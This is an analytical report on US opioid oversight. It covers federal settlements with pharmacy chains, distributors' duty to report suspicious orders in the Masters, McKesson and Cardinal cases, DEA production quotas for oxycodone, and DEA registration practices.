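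The federal government's cases against the three chains focused on those company decisions. The Justice Department alleged that CVS staffed its pharmacies too thinly for pharmacists to both meet their targets and do the legally required checks, and that it stopped pharmacists from warning one another about certain prescribers. The department made a similar claim in *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350M* (2025), and also alleged that Walgreens refused to share its internal data on prescribers with the pharmacists who had to assess their prescriptions.

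The government alleged that Walmart pharmacists reported suspected pill mills to the corporate compliance team, including on thousands of "refusal-to-fill" forms, and that the company failed to act. JC Post's *Walmart to pay $50 million for illegally filling unlawful opioid prescriptions* (2026) reproduces part of the government's account, in which a compliance director wrote in an email that driving sales was "a far better use" of managers' time than analysing the forms.

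Former employees started five of the underlying lawsuits, four against Walgreens and one against CVS. Whistleblowers receive part of any money the government recovers (17.25% of the false-claims portion in the Walgreens settlement), which gives them a reason to press weak claims as well as strong ones. The former employees could also describe conditions inside the companies that an outside investigator would struggle to see.

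None of the three cases ended with a court deciding whether the allegations were true.

| | Walgreens | CVS | Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal complaint | Filed January 2025 | Unsealed December 2024 | Filed December 2020, amended 2022 |
| Main allegation | Knowingly filled millions of unlawful prescriptions, August 2012 to March 2023 | Knowingly filled unlawful prescriptions from October 2013 | Knowingly filled thousands of invalid prescriptions from June 2013 |
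| Settlement | $300 million, April 2025, plus $50 million if the company is sold before fiscal year 2032 | $315 million, October 2026 | $50 million, August 2026 |
| Found or admitted | No determination of liability | No admission of wrongdoing | No admission of wrongdoing |

The Associated Press' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026) reports the CVS terms. News Radio 1450 WILM's *Walmart Pays 50-Million Dollars In DOJ Opioid Suit* (2026) reports that Walmart admitted nothing and must introduce stricter pharmacy checks. The Delaware court then closed the case, according to Mealey's *Walmart Agrees To Pay $50M To End Alleged CSA Violations* (2026). State and local governments sued the chains separately.

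The settlement amounts don't reliably show who behaved worst. The government based the Walgreens amount on what the company could afford, and a company may settle even a case it expects to win, because a trial would cost more.

Walgreens had already paid $80 million in June 2013 to settle DEA claims about a Florida distribution centre and six Florida pharmacies. Nearly all the conduct the government alleged in 2025 came after that payment, so if the allegations are true, the earlier penalty did not fix the problem. The 2025 agreement has more specific terms. For seven years Walgreens must verify that its pharmacies have enough staff to meet their legal duties, and it must keep a system for blocking prescribers it learns are writing illegitimate prescriptions. These terms directly address the pharmacists' alleged lack of time and information.

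### Blamed for filling and for refusing

The chains complained that critics blamed their pharmacists both for filling opioid prescriptions and for turning patients away. CVS argued in 2024 that the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice", the Associated Press reports. Walgreens had filed its own suit in Texas asking a court to declare what the law required, and agreed to drop it as part of the settlement.

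When CVS asked the judge in 2025 to dismiss most of the claims, it also argued that the government had failed to show that its pharmacists knew the prescriptions were unlawful, according to Buffalo's Fire's *CVS seeks dismissal of federal opioid prescription lawsuit* (2025). Its lawyers noted that the government had information about patients' conditions, their diagnoses and the tests their doctors ordered, The Boston Globe reported. A pharmacist serving a queue of customers usually has much less information.

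Much of this is fair. The regulation gives pharmacists no list of red flags and no rule for how many are too many. Even a conscientious pharmacist with an hour to spare would find the man with the 120 tablets a hard case. A company that told its staff to refuse everyone like him would hurt many people in real pain.

The defence is much weaker against the government's central allegations, which were about prescribers whom the companies already had reason to distrust. Once a chain's own pharmacists have repeatedly reported a doctor, headquarters can investigate him without settling how to recognise pain in general. Uncertainty about the standard is also a reason to give pharmacists more time and better information, but the government alleged that the chains gave them less of both. If that is true, the companies made a difficult judgement harder and then cited the difficulty in their defence.

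The legal test may even have encouraged this. Liability depends on knowledge, and a pharmacist sees one customer, while head office can see every prescription a doctor's patients have filled at thousands of branches. If only the pharmacist's knowledge counted, a chain would be legally safer if it withheld this information from its pharmacists. In the Walmart case, the government alleged that the compliance team's knowledge made the company liable, whatever the pharmacist at the counter knew. Walmart settled, so no trial tested whether the evidence supported that claim.

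## Distributors and the duty to report suspicious orders

A distributor's staff see what each pharmacy orders every month and can compare it with other customers' orders, as H.D. Smith could with Sav-Rite's enormous orders in Kermit. But they rarely see a prescription and never meet the patients who take the pills.

Section 1301.74(b) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a distributor to "design and operate a system" that brings suspicious orders to its attention, and to tell the local DEA office about them "when discovered". Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

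Any one of these features is enough to make an order suspicious. If a pharmacy that usually buys 2,000 oxycodone tablets a month in one order starts buying them in ten small orders, its orders are unusually frequent even though the monthly total hasn't changed. A pharmacy that buys almost nothing but oxycodone departs from the normal pattern even if its orders never grow, because ordinary pharmacies also sell antibiotics and blood pressure tablets.

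### Reporting an order and refusing to ship it

Section 1301.74(b) requires distributors to report suspicious orders to the DEA but doesn't mention refusing to ship them. On a literal reading, a distributor could report an order and still ship the pills to the pharmacy the same day.

The DEA (2006) rejected that reading in a letter to every registered distributor that September. Joseph Rannazzisi, who signed it, argued that the CSA's broader requirement to maintain effective controls against diversion meant distributors must also use due diligence to avoid filling suspicious orders that might be diverted. They could not "turn a blind eye" just because the customer held a DEA registration. In December 2007 he wrote again, to manufacturers as well as distributors, and told them to analyse each suspicious order before completing the sale. Reporting the order would not excuse a company that knew,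 or should have known, that the drugs were being diverted.

Between the two letters, the DEA enforced this duty against Southwood Pharmaceuticals, a California company. Southwood had begun selling hydrocodone to Florida-based internet pharmacies in December 2005. Many of the pharmacies' prescriptions came from doctors who had never examined the patient. In less than four weeks, Southwood sold one of these pharmacies, Medipharm, about 817,000 doses, or 109 times what it typically sold an ordinary pharmacy in a month.

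In July 2006 DEA officials told Southwood on a conference call that these customers were probably breaking the law. The company sent questionnaires but kept shipping, even to pharmacies that apparently never replied. That November it sold 2.1 million doses to a single pharmacy. Southwood never reported an order as suspicious. The manager responsible later testified that after the call he had considered all the pharmacies suspicious, but had not reported them because they were already under investigation.

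The DEA revoked Southwood's registration in 2007, although an administrative law judge had recommended a lighter penalty. The agency faulted the company for filling suspicious orders as well as for failing to report them, so distributors now knew that they could lose their registration for filling such orders.

The leading court ruling on both duties is *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Masters was a wholesaler that had lost its registration over oxycodone sales. Judge Pillard called the reporting duty "relatively modest" because a distributor only has to pass on basic information about certain orders. After reporting an order, the distributor must either decline to ship it or investigate and ship it only if diversion looks unlikely. A distributor may also investigate first and report only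 the orders that still look suspicious, but then it must investigate properly.

The case also depended on how much doubt makes an order suspicious. The administrative law judge who first heard it thought Masters had to report an order only if the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs, and by that standard she found one failure to report. The DEA's acting administrator replied that a suspicion can rest on slight or inconclusive evidence, and he found hundreds of failures. The appeals court accepted his reading.

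The judges upheld the revocation on the reporting failures alone. They therefore did not need to rule on Masters's argument that the DEA had invented the duty not to ship without the public consultation that a new rule requires. *Masters* describes that duty clearly, but the duty still rests on the DEA's interpretation of "effective controls" and on the agency's past decisions.

### How threshold monitoring works

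The law sets no limit on how much a pharmacy may order. Many distributors set their own limits, according to DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023), and the DEA has no role in choosing them. Masters built a system of such limits after a 2009 settlement, in which it paid $500,000 over claims that it had sold hydrocodone to rogue internet pharmacies without reporting the orders.

Masters' computer program set a pharmacy's limit for each drug at its highest monthly purchase in the past six months. If that was 5,000 oxycodone tablets and the pharmacy had bought 4,600 in the past 30 days, the program would hold an order for 1,000 more because it would bring the total to 5,600. The program also held orders that came more often than usual or departed from the customer's normal ordering pattern.

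An employee then had to phone the pharmacy, ask for an explanation and verify it independently. She also had to obtain a utilisation report, which listed everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month, and read the distributor's file on the pharmacy. The file might include notes from a site visit, for example that the car park was full of cars with out-of-state number plates. If everything was consistent with a legitimate business, she could release the order. Otherwise, Masters' written procedure required staff to report the order to the DEA and not fill it.

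### Where the method breaks down

A limit based on a pharmacy's past purchases doesn't work if those purchases were already too large. If a distributor had set Sav-Rite's limit from the pharmacy's order history, Sav-Rite could have gone on buying hundreds of thousands of doses a month without triggering a hold. Rannazzisi had written in his second letter that a system that checks only for growth will miss a pharmacy that placed huge orders from the start.

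The limit can also rise over time. Under Masters' method, each excess order that staff released could become part of the next limit. If a pharmacy exceeded its limit by 10% every month and staff always released the orders, its purchases would more than triple in a year.

Staff can defeat even a well-chosen limit. Masters' employees deleted some held orders and cut others until they no longer exceeded the limit, then shipped what remained and reported nothing. Although this may have kept some pills off the market, as Pillard acknowledged, the employees also hid from the DEA that pharmacies had tried to buy unusual amounts. Such an attempt is itself strong evidence that something is wrong.

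In other cases, employees called the pharmacy and accepted almost any answer. City View, a Florida pharmacy, explained its large oxycodone orders by saying it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical centre. Masters' files did not include the names of the homes or the number of residents. Another pharmacy said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked whether they were the kind who prescribe strong opioids. Employees often noted that they were filling an order "with reservation", which suggests they didn't believe the pharmacy's explanation.

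Some of the warning signs could be recognized without medical knowledge. One pharmacy was paying Masters $39 for oxycodone when insurers reimbursed only $32, so it was hard to see how it made a profit unless other customers were paying much more in cash. At another pharmacy, customers paid cash for 85% of prescriptions for controlled drugs.

No distributor's system can show what a pharmacy buys from other suppliers. A pharmacy with three wholesalers can buy three times as much as any one of them would allow without exceeding any limit. Rannazzisi's first letter listed buying the same drug from several distributors as a sign of diversion, but a distributor would have to learn about it from the pharmacy or someone else.

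### McKesson's Colorado warehouse

In 2008, long before its best-known penalty, McKesson agreed to set up a new company-wide monitoring system. The largest drug distributor in the United States also paid $13.25 million to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, without admitting wrongdoing. *Following the Pills*, Fry's (2017) investigation for Fortune, describes what happened next at McKesson's distribution centre in Aurora, Colorado, which had been central to the 2008 case.

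The new program gave each customer a monthly threshold for controlled drugs and provided for three levels of review. From June 2008 to May 2013, the Aurora centre processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 as suspicious, or about one in 100,000. It filed all 16 reports in March 2012, and they all concerned one pharmacy in Fort Lupton that McKesson had already stopped doing business with.

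The government's explanation was that staff kept changing the thresholds. DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement For Failure To Report* alleges that the centre raised limits when pharmacies asked, and sometimes without a request when a customer was approaching its limit. It allegedly set other limits so high that the pharmacy would never reach them. Fry reports that investigators found the recorded reasons for some increases unconvincing, including the Fourth of July and the closure of a nearby pharmacy years earlier.

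McKesson denied these allegations. It told Fry that only its regulatory staff could raise a threshold and that their pay had never depended on sales of controlled drugs. It also said it had designed the program to find suspicious customers because it thought this was a more practical way to stop diversion than reporting isolated orders. When it decided a customer was suspicious, it said, it would stop supplying that customer and send the DEA some examples of the customer's orders.

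That approach fits poorly with a rule that requires a report when the distributor discovers a suspicious order, because the DEA might hear nothing until the customer had gone. It makes some sense, though, since a single order is often hard to judge without knowing who placed it. McKesson also found very few suspicious customers in Aurora this way. It missed Platte Valley Family Pharmacy, whose manager, Jeffrey Clawson, had previously run a pharmacy that figured in the investigation behind the 2008 settlement. McKesson's own sales records contained a warning, since the volume of 30-milligram oxycodone it supplied to Platte Valley rose by 1,469% between 2008 and 2011. Colorado prosecutors charged Clawson and 14 others in January 2013 over an oxycodone ring, and he received a 15-year sentence. According to Fry, McKesson had supplied the ring unwittingly.

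Dozens of DEA agents inspected McKesson's Aurora centre in March 2013. Between June and November that year, the centre reported 2,447 suspicious orders, many of them months or years old, and cut off more than 20 independent pharmacies. Some of those reports may have been defensive, since the company now had reason to over-report. Still, most of the old orders must have been in McKesson's records all along, so a lack of data cannot explain why it didn't report them earlier.

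DEA's *McKesson Settlement* alleges that another McKesson centre, in Washington Court House, Ohio, failed to report suspicious orders from January 2009 to August 2013. The centre supplied pharmacies in Kentucky, Ohio and West Virginia, three of the states from which people had driven to Florida's pill mills. Twelve US Attorney's Offices eventually had open investigations of McKesson.

In January 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million, then a record for a distributor. It also agreed to stop selling controlled drugs from centres in Colorado, Ohio, Michigan and Florida for several years, in stages, and to accept five years of stricter compliance terms under an independent monitor. The company acknowledged that it had failed to identify and report some orders it should have detected, and said it had settled to move beyond its disagreements with the government. The Aurora centre kept its registration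 throughout the investigation, so almost four years passed between the inspection and the agreement to suspend its sales.

### Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen

Cardinal Health, another of the largest distributors, received a clear warning in January 2008, when its consultant Ronald Buzzeo, a former DEA official, sent a report to one of the company's lawyers. Legal Reader's *Cardinal Health Fined for Violating Federal Opioid Guidelines* (2019) quotes the report, which became public years later through lawsuits over the opioid crisis.

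Buzzeo described a process in which Cardinal held any order above three times the average. Staff cut the order to that threshold, shipped the reduced amount and investigated the rest. If they could not clear the order, they withheld the excess but did not report it to the DEA. A pharmacy that averaged 10,000 tablets per order and asked for 50,000 would still have received 30,000, and the DEA would not have known about the larger request.

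He advised Cardinal to report every order that staff could not clear and to cancel the entire order. Cardinal later paid $44 million to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders between 2009 and 2012, after receiving that advice. The company maintains that it complied with the CSA. It says it commissioned the report while adapting to "significantly changing guidance" from the DEA, and that the report helped it change its program. Cardinal also fought a DEA suspension order in court.

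The DEA acted earlier against AmerisourceBergen, the third of the big distributors. In 2007 it temporarily suspended the Orlando centre's licence to distribute controlled drugs. Drug Topics' *Distribution stopped at AmerisourceBergen Orlando facility* reports the agency's claim that the company had failed to prevent the diversion of hydrocodone to four internet pharmacies between January 2006 and January 2007. The suspension threatened to disrupt supplies to some 1,400 pharmacies in Florida, almost all of which were not involved in the case.

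According to 2008 congressional testimony quoted in Drug Channels' *DEA's Anti-Diversion Strategy* (2008), the DEA had suspended seven wholesale distributors since starting its campaign against suppliers of internet pharmacies, and two Fortune 500 companies owned four of them. By then, any large distributor had good reason to know that the DEA took diversion seriously.

### The distributors' defence

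Distributors complained, with some reason, that the rule was too vague to follow. It set no numerical threshold for an "unusual" order. Rannazzisi told companies in 2007 that rigid formulas might miss suspicious orders, that the DEA endorsed no particular system, and that they should no longer treat any past communication as approval. McKesson says it briefed the DEA on its program in 2008 and heard of no problem for years. The DEA had promised Masters written notice if a 2009 review of its system proved unsatisfactory, but never sent any. When Southwood asked whether it should stop selling to the internet pharmacies, officials replied that this was a business decision. Courts had held that the DEA had no power to tell a distributor whether to sell. In the DEA's view, even its own administrative law judge misunderstood what counts as suspicious.

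The worst failures were clear-cut, although a company acting in good faith could easily have drawn the line in the wrong place. Masters wrote a procedure and then ignored it. As for the missing notice, the DEA reviewed the system when it was only days old, so inspectors could judge it only on paper. They told Masters that the policies could work "if properly implemented". Cardinal's consultant told the company plainly what to report. A clearer definition of "unusual" would not have helped an employee who had already seen that an order was over the limit and reduced it to avoid a report.

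Distributors also argued that they could not see patients and were filling orders from licensed pharmacies, which were filling prescriptions from licensed doctors. A wholesaler cannot tell whether a particular patient needs oxycodone, but the rule never required it to. The 2006 letter suggested ten questions to ask a questionable pharmacy, none of which required a patient's medical file. They included what share of the pharmacy's business came from controlled drugs and whether a few doctors wrote most of the prescriptions.

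American Pain's doctors and Sav-Rite all had licences, which points to a deeper problem with the argument from licences. If the pharmacist trusts the doctor's signature and the wholesaler trusts the pharmacist's registration, one corrupt doctor can get pills past both. The law gives each business separate duties so that the next business in the chain can catch a failure at the one before it.

Distributors' fear of cutting off patients deserves more sympathy. A pharmacy's orders may jump because a rival has closed or a cancer clinic has opened nearby, and a distributor that refuses to ship could leave people in severe pain. Limits on orders can also restrict the supply of controlled medicines that treat opioid addiction, a concern the DEA addressed in its 2023 guidance.

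The risk to patients is a good reason to investigate an order before refusing it, but a much weaker reason not to report it, because a report alone doesn't deprive anyone of medicine, and a distributor that clears the order may still ship it. Once a distributor has called an order suspicious, however, it has to investigate or refuse the sale, and if it ships carelessly, its own report becomes evidence against it. A distributor that never reports avoids these burdens and keeps the customer. Cardinal complained that it did not know what the DEA did with the reports, "if anything", so reporting may also have seemed pointless.

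The evidence against the companies is uneven. The case against Masters is the strongest, because an appeals court reviewed detailed findings and upheld them. McKesson admitted some failures but disputed the motive, and because it settled, no court tested the allegations about thresholds. The public evidence against Cardinal includes its consultant's description of the process, but the DEA's claims never went to trial. AmerisourceBergen's Orlando suspension rested on allegations about four customers, so it is little evidence of how the company treated the rest.

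### The rule today

Congress wrote the reporting duty into the CSA itself in 2018, through the SUPPORT Act. Every registrant must now run a system to identify suspicious orders, and must notify the DEA when it discovers a suspicious order or series of orders. The statutory definition lists the same three features as the old regulation, and neither list is exhaustive. As the DEA summarises them, the act's reporting provisions do not separately require registrants to withhold suspicious shipments, so the duty to withhold still depends on the general requirement to guard against diversion.

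Distributors used to report suspicious orders to their local DEA office. They must now send reports to a central database, the Suspicious Orders Reporting System, according to DEA's 2024 presentation *ARCOS Targeting*. This should make it easier for investigators to notice when several distributors have reported the same pharmacy.

The DEA proposed new regulations in *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (November 2020) but has not completed them. In *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas*, a 2026 letter published by the Brookings Institution, Wosińska and Graham urged the agency to finish the "long-pending" rule.

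On July 29, 2026, the DEA (2026) listed a 60-day notice with the same title as the 2020 proposal. Agencies use such notices to invite comments on the information they collect before asking the White House budget office to approve the collection. DEA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* follows this procedure for a different form. The July notice is therefore probably about reporting paperwork, and would not by itself change which orders a distributor must report or refuse. The DEA's list of notices up to October 9 includes no final rule on suspicious orders.

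## Production quotas: a national cap that followed demand

The DEA sets a yearly national quota for every Schedule I or II drug, including oxycodone. In principle, it could use these quotas to hold down supply even when doctors, pharmacists and wholesalers all failed to, but it let the oxycodone quota more than quadruple in eleven years.

### How the DEA sets the quotas

The national limit is called the aggregate production quota. The DEA's administrator sets it after considering an estimate of medical need from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.

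The DEA then divides the total among companies. A company that makes the raw drug receives an individual manufacturing quota, and these quotas together cannot exceed the total. A company that buys the raw drug to press into tablets or repackage needs a procurement quota, which limits how much it may acquire. Purdue needed one for the oxycodone in OxyContin. According to *Bound by Quota* (Wosińska and Graham, 2026), the DEA was making 4,000 decisions a year about individual factories even before it began splitting the quotas into smaller categories in 2023.

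The DEA sets the quotas by weight, so a kilogram of oxycodone counts the same whether it becomes tablets for people recovering from surgery or the 30-milligram tablets that American Pain sold.

To set the totals for 2026, the DEA considered the previous year's manufacturing quotas, current sales and inventories, expected exports, research needs and companies' applications for the coming year, according to its *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026). It also looked at past trends and the FDA's projections of use. Most of these figures measure how much of a drug people bought or are likely to buy, not how much went to patients who needed it.

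### Oxycodone's rise and fall

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General traced the oxycodone quota from 2002 to 2018. The 2026 figure in the table comes from the DEA's order and covers oxycodone for sale.

| Year | Oxycodone quota (kg) |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 |
| 2013 | 153,750 |
| 2014 | 149,375 |
| 2015 | 141,375 |
| 2016 | 139,150 |
| 2017 | 101,500 |
| 2018 | 95,692 |
| 2026 | 50,238 |

The 2013 quota would have been enough for more than five billion 30-milligram tablets, although it also covered exports and reserve stocks. It was over 400% of the 2002 quota, a rise of 346%. Many reports wrongly say it rose by 400%, and the Inspector General revised the audit to clarify the figure.

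Even the correct percentage needs careful interpretation, because 2002 was an unusually strict year. The DEA had approved Purdue's first request for oxycodone in 1996, then noticed how fast sales were growing and asked the company to justify further increases. In 2002 the agency gave Purdue less than the company wanted and also held down the national quota. The quota rose in the following years.

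### Why the cap did not stop the growth

A national quota can exist for years without restricting sales. Suppose patients need 90 units of a drug every year. In the first year, dealers and other unauthorised users take another 10, and the amount they want grows by half each year. The regulator cannot tell the two groups apart. It sets each quota at the previous year's sales plus 25%, so that patients won't run short if demand rises.

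| Year | Legitimate use | Diverted use | Total demand | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 90 | 15 | 105 | 125 |
| 3 | 90 | 23 | 113 | 131 |
| 4 | 90 | 34 | 124 | 141 |
| 5 | 90 | 51 | 141 | 155 |
| 6 | 90 | 76 | 166 | 176 |
| 7 | 90 | 114 | 204 | 207 |
| 8 | 90 | 171 | 261 | 255 |

The quota prevents no sales until year eight, when buyers want 261 units and manufacturers may make only 255. By then about two thirds of sales are diverted. Even after that, the formula would let sales grow by 25% a year.

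If the regulator had frozen the quota at 125 units instead, it would have started to limit production in year five. But diverters would still have obtained pills, since they may be willing to pay more than patients' insurers, as some of Masters' customers apparently found. A strict cap limits the total harm, but it also keeps some patients from getting pills they need.

The example is simplified. The real DEA also considered inventories and the FDA's estimates, and it could refuse requests, as it did in 2002. The example holds legitimate use flat, but it actually grew because doctors came to accept opioids for many more conditions. Much of the growth was probably overprescribing, which fits neither column. Nobody knows what share of the 2013 quota was diverted, and it can't be calculated from the example. The example shows only that a regulator who relies on past sales can approve rapid growth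 in diversion without making an obviously reckless decision.

### Who was responsible for the increase

Manufacturers said in their defense that they made only what the DEA allowed. That is a fair response to a charge of illegal production but a weak one to the broader complaint, because a quota permits a company to make a drug without requiring it to. Companies applied for the amounts they wanted, and Purdue's marketing had helped create the demand that its applications cited.

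The DEA said that it depended on industry data and could not easily separate medical need from misuse. In 2003 it had told congressional auditors how difficult it was to set a quota that would supply patients and still limit abuse. The difficulty was real, because a national sales total does not show whether a prescription came from a pill mill or a cancer clinic.

Critics replied that the DEA already had the authority to cut quotas and should have used it sooner. The Inspector General's audit supports the claim about authority. Long before 2018, the regulations let the administrator consider "any relevant factor", and acting administrator Chuck Rosenberg relied on them for the large cut in 2017. The DEA had also seen enough evidence to restrain Purdue in 2002. Uncertainty about the exact need might excuse a quota that was 20% too high, but it is a poor excuse for approving increases for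 a decade while overdose deaths rose.

### The 2018 rule and the diversion estimates

In March 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions told the DEA to consider changing how it set quotas. The resulting rule took effect that August and listed diversion and the opioid epidemic among the factors the agency can weigh. Since the administrator could already consider anything relevant, the rule mostly made diversion harder to ignore.

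Congress went further that October with the SUPPORT Act. It requires the DEA to estimate the diversion of fentanyl, hydrocodone, hydromorphone, oxycodone and oxymorphone, and to subtract each estimate from that drug's quota.

The DEA bases its estimates partly on red flags in state prescription monitoring databases, which record the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense to each patient. It looks for overprescribing, doctor shopping and cash payments, and considers overdose death rates. Commenters on the 2026 quotas objected that a patient may change doctors because the old one retired, or pay cash after losing insurance. The DEA answered that few legitimate prescriptions would meet its criteria and that those few were unlikely to affect the total much. It cited its own experience as support and gave no error rate.

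The estimate probably also misses a lot of diversion. Many shared pills come from someone with a single prescriber. If that person used insurance and filled an ordinary prescription, none of the red flags would appear. Overdose deaths don't help much in measuring the missed diversion, because most opioid deaths now involve illicitly made fentanyl.

Whether it makes sense for the DEA to subtract diverted drugs depends on whether its starting figure includes them. Wosińska (2026), in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, argues that an estimate of medical need does not. If patients need 90 units and diverters take 10, subtracting 10 from 90 leaves a quota of 80, and patients still have to compete with diverters for those 80 units.

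Her objection is right if the starting figure measures need. But the DEA's order describes the FDA's figures as including observed and projected use, and observed use includes prescriptions that patients later sold. If the starting figure is 100 units of total use, subtracting 10 for diversion gives the correct quota of 90. Even if every number were accurate, though, some patients would still go short because nothing ensures that the 90 units reach them.

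### Whether the cuts reduced prescribing

The first large cut mostly followed a fall in prescribing that had already begun. National opioid prescribing peaked in 2012, but the oxycodone quota did not fall sharply until 2017. The DEA attributed much of that cut to dropping a 25% buffer it had added each year since 2013 to guard against shortages. Removing a buffer of that size from the 2016 quota would lower it to about 111,300 kilograms, roughly three quarters of the way to the 2017 figure. Most of the cut therefore probably removed quota that manufacturers weren't using.

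Because of the buffer, the 2013 peak also overstates how much oxycodone factories made. Quotas are ceilings, so the size of an increase or cut doesn't show how many more or fewer pills were produced.

Wosińska credits prescription databases, prescribing guidelines and enforcement against pill mills with reducing inappropriate use of oral opioids. In principle, those measures can separate good prescribing from bad. Her account fits the timing, though a quota that kept tightening could still have discouraged some manufacturers or prevented a rebound.

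It is harder to tell whether the more recent cuts led or followed demand. The DEA proposed cutting quotas for six opioids by another 10% in 2019 (Brennan, 2018, *DOJ, DEA Seek 10% Reduction in Opioid Manufacturing*). Its proposal for 2026 would be the tenth consecutive yearly cut in opioid quotas (Anson, 2025, *'Stop This Insanity'*). The final oxycodone quota for 2026 is about a third of the 2013 peak but still 46% above the 2002 level.

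Once a quota limits sales, sales figures no longer measure what patients need. If patients need 100 units and the quota is 95, manufacturers sell 95, and the regulator who looks at sales the next year sees demand of 95. Wosińska and Graham warn that each year's shortfall can lower the next year's quota. The method that let the cap rise with diversion could therefore also lower it below medical need, and the DEA's sales figures would not show the shortage.

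### Evidence on shortages

The DEA allowed only 15 days for comments on its proposed 2026 quotas, partly because of a government shutdown, and received 5,044. Many came from patients who said they had gone from pharmacy to pharmacy to fill an opioid prescription. Sixty people asked for a public hearing, but the agency declined to hold one. The comments are good evidence that some patients have had trouble filling prescriptions, but people without trouble had little reason to write, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how common the problem is.

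The DEA replied that the FDA listed no nationwide shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone, but Anson reported that the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists considered oxycodone to be in short supply. A pharmacy can also run out when there is no national shortage. Some commenters blamed distributors' limits on pharmacy orders, and the DEA pointed out that its quotas do not set those limits.

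The evidence of a problem is stronger for morphine. Chad Kollas, a palliative care physician in Florida, told Pain News Network that major shortages of morphine tablets in 2025 had lasted three to four months and disrupted care. *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise* (Anson, 2026) reported that the DEA had proposed a slight cut in morphine for 2026 but raised the quota by 10.5%. Kollas suspected that complaints about the shortages had influenced the decision.

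Hospitals have had shortages of injectable morphine, fentanyl and hydromorphone. The DEA argues that the national caps rarely cause these shortages, because injectable products use less than 5% of the relevant quotas. This is a reasonable defence of the totals, but a much weaker defence of how the agency divides them.

Suppose one company holds quota for 60 units of an injectable opioid and a second holds quota for 40. Contamination closes the first company's factory. The second has spare machines and could make 30 more units, but its quota limits it to 40. The country is then short of the drug even though production is far below the national cap. According to Wosińska, the DEA believes it can't reassign the first company's unused quota until that company gives it up. Companies may hesitate to do this because it could reduce the quota they receive later.

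Timing makes this worse because an injectable drug can take more than six months to produce, so a manufacturer needs to know its quota well before the year begins. The SUPPORT Act set December 1 as the deadline for each manufacturer's quota, but the DEA did not finalise even the national totals for 2026 until January 5. In 2023, the DEA had also switched to quarterly allocations, although manufacturers warned that this would make planning "extremely difficult if not untenable". It changed course only when shortages of injectable opioids looked imminent.

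In a survey that Wosińska cites, 79% of hospital pharmacy executives said that shortages of the three injectable opioids had forced meaningful changes to patient care. The survey did not measure how much quotas contributed to that harm. Factory problems start many shortages, and thin profits on generic drugs discourage companies from keeping spare capacity. Quotas probably do more to prolong shortages than to start them.

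In its January 2026 order, the DEA described the opioid totals as sufficient for all legitimate needs. In November it raised the year's hydromorphone quota using its powers to relieve shortages, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Proposes Changes to Drug Quota Applications* (2026). The agency evidently came to think that the national total mattered, at least for that drug.

### Proposals to change the system

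In May 2026 the DEA proposed a rule that would divide several types of quota into domestic and export portions. The rule would also require manufacturers to report how long each stage of production takes. The agency expects this information to help it adjust quotas faster when a shortage is likely.

Wosińska and Graham think the proposal addresses the wrong problem. Better information about production schedules helps only if the DEA then lets companies change their plans, and each new category creates another limit that can be too low while quota in other categories goes unused. They would have companies report exports without needing a separate quota for them, and let manufacturers carry unused quota into the next year.

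In a September 2026 paper, Wosińska proposes a bigger change. Congress would have the FDA set the quotas, while the DEA would keep its power to register, inspect and suspend companies. She argues that deciding how much medicine a country needs is a medical question, and notes that in 1963 a commission appointed by President Kennedy recommended giving the job to a health agency. Congress instead gave it to the attorney general in 1970.

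Her main argument is that an enforcement agency will tend to cut quotas too much, because Congress and the press will blame it for pills that reach dealers but are less likely to notice a patient who could not get treatment. The FDA is responsible for shortages and already knows which factories are reliable, so it could give more quota to companies likely to deliver.

This argument is persuasive for injectable drugs, which people seldom divert compared with tablets and which hospitals cannot easily replace. It is less convincing for the period before 2013, when the DEA allowed too much production. The DEA was already using the FDA's estimates of medical need, and the FDA would have had the same difficulty separating need from misuse. Wosińska would address this by giving the FDA better prescribing data and relying on conditions for prescribing and dispensing, without lowering the quota to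 account for diversion. The quota would then have a smaller role in preventing diversion, which may be all that a national total can achieve.

For now, the DEA still sets the quotas. It proposed the 2027 totals in November 2026 and is accepting comments until December 10.

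## Registration and suspension, and the 2016 Act that changed them

Quotas limit how much oxycodone companies make, but not who handles it afterwards. The DEA controls that through registration, which in principle lets it keep dishonest people out of the closed system and remove those who got in. In practice it admitted almost any doctor or pharmacy with a state licence, and from 2013 it rarely used suspension, its fastest way of removing them. The number of suspensions had collapsed three years before Congress passed the 2016 law that many people blamed for the decline.

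### How doctors and pharmacies get in

DEA investigators inspect manufacturers, distributors, importers, exporters and addiction treatment programs before registering them. Official policy also calls for an inspection when someone who has lost a registration applies again. Investigators rarely inspect new doctors, dentists or pharmacies. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, which interviewed DEA staff in 2017 and 2018, found only two field divisions that routinely investigated new pharmacies. The others registered any pharmacy with a valid state licence.

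The main check on most applicants was a set of questions on the application form about past trouble with state licences and allegations of misconduct. Several investigators told the auditors that if a licensed applicant answered no, the DEA approved the application without asking the state medical or pharmacy board. One investigator said that some of her colleagues did not follow up even when the answer was yes.

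A DEA official replied that, with 1.7 million registrants, the agency could not know who was lying unless it already had damaging information. That objection is partly fair. State boards license doctors, and a full investigation of every new dentist would take investigators away from suspected pill mills. But asking a board whether it has ever suspended someone's licence takes far less work than an inspection and would catch the simplest lies.

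The DEA's own policies made background checks harder. A 2011 policy, which Rannazzisi signed, barred diversion staff from using the FBI's criminal records database to check registrants' employees, and from using the DEA's database of drug investigations. They had to use a commercial database instead, which limited the criminal checks they could run on applicants.

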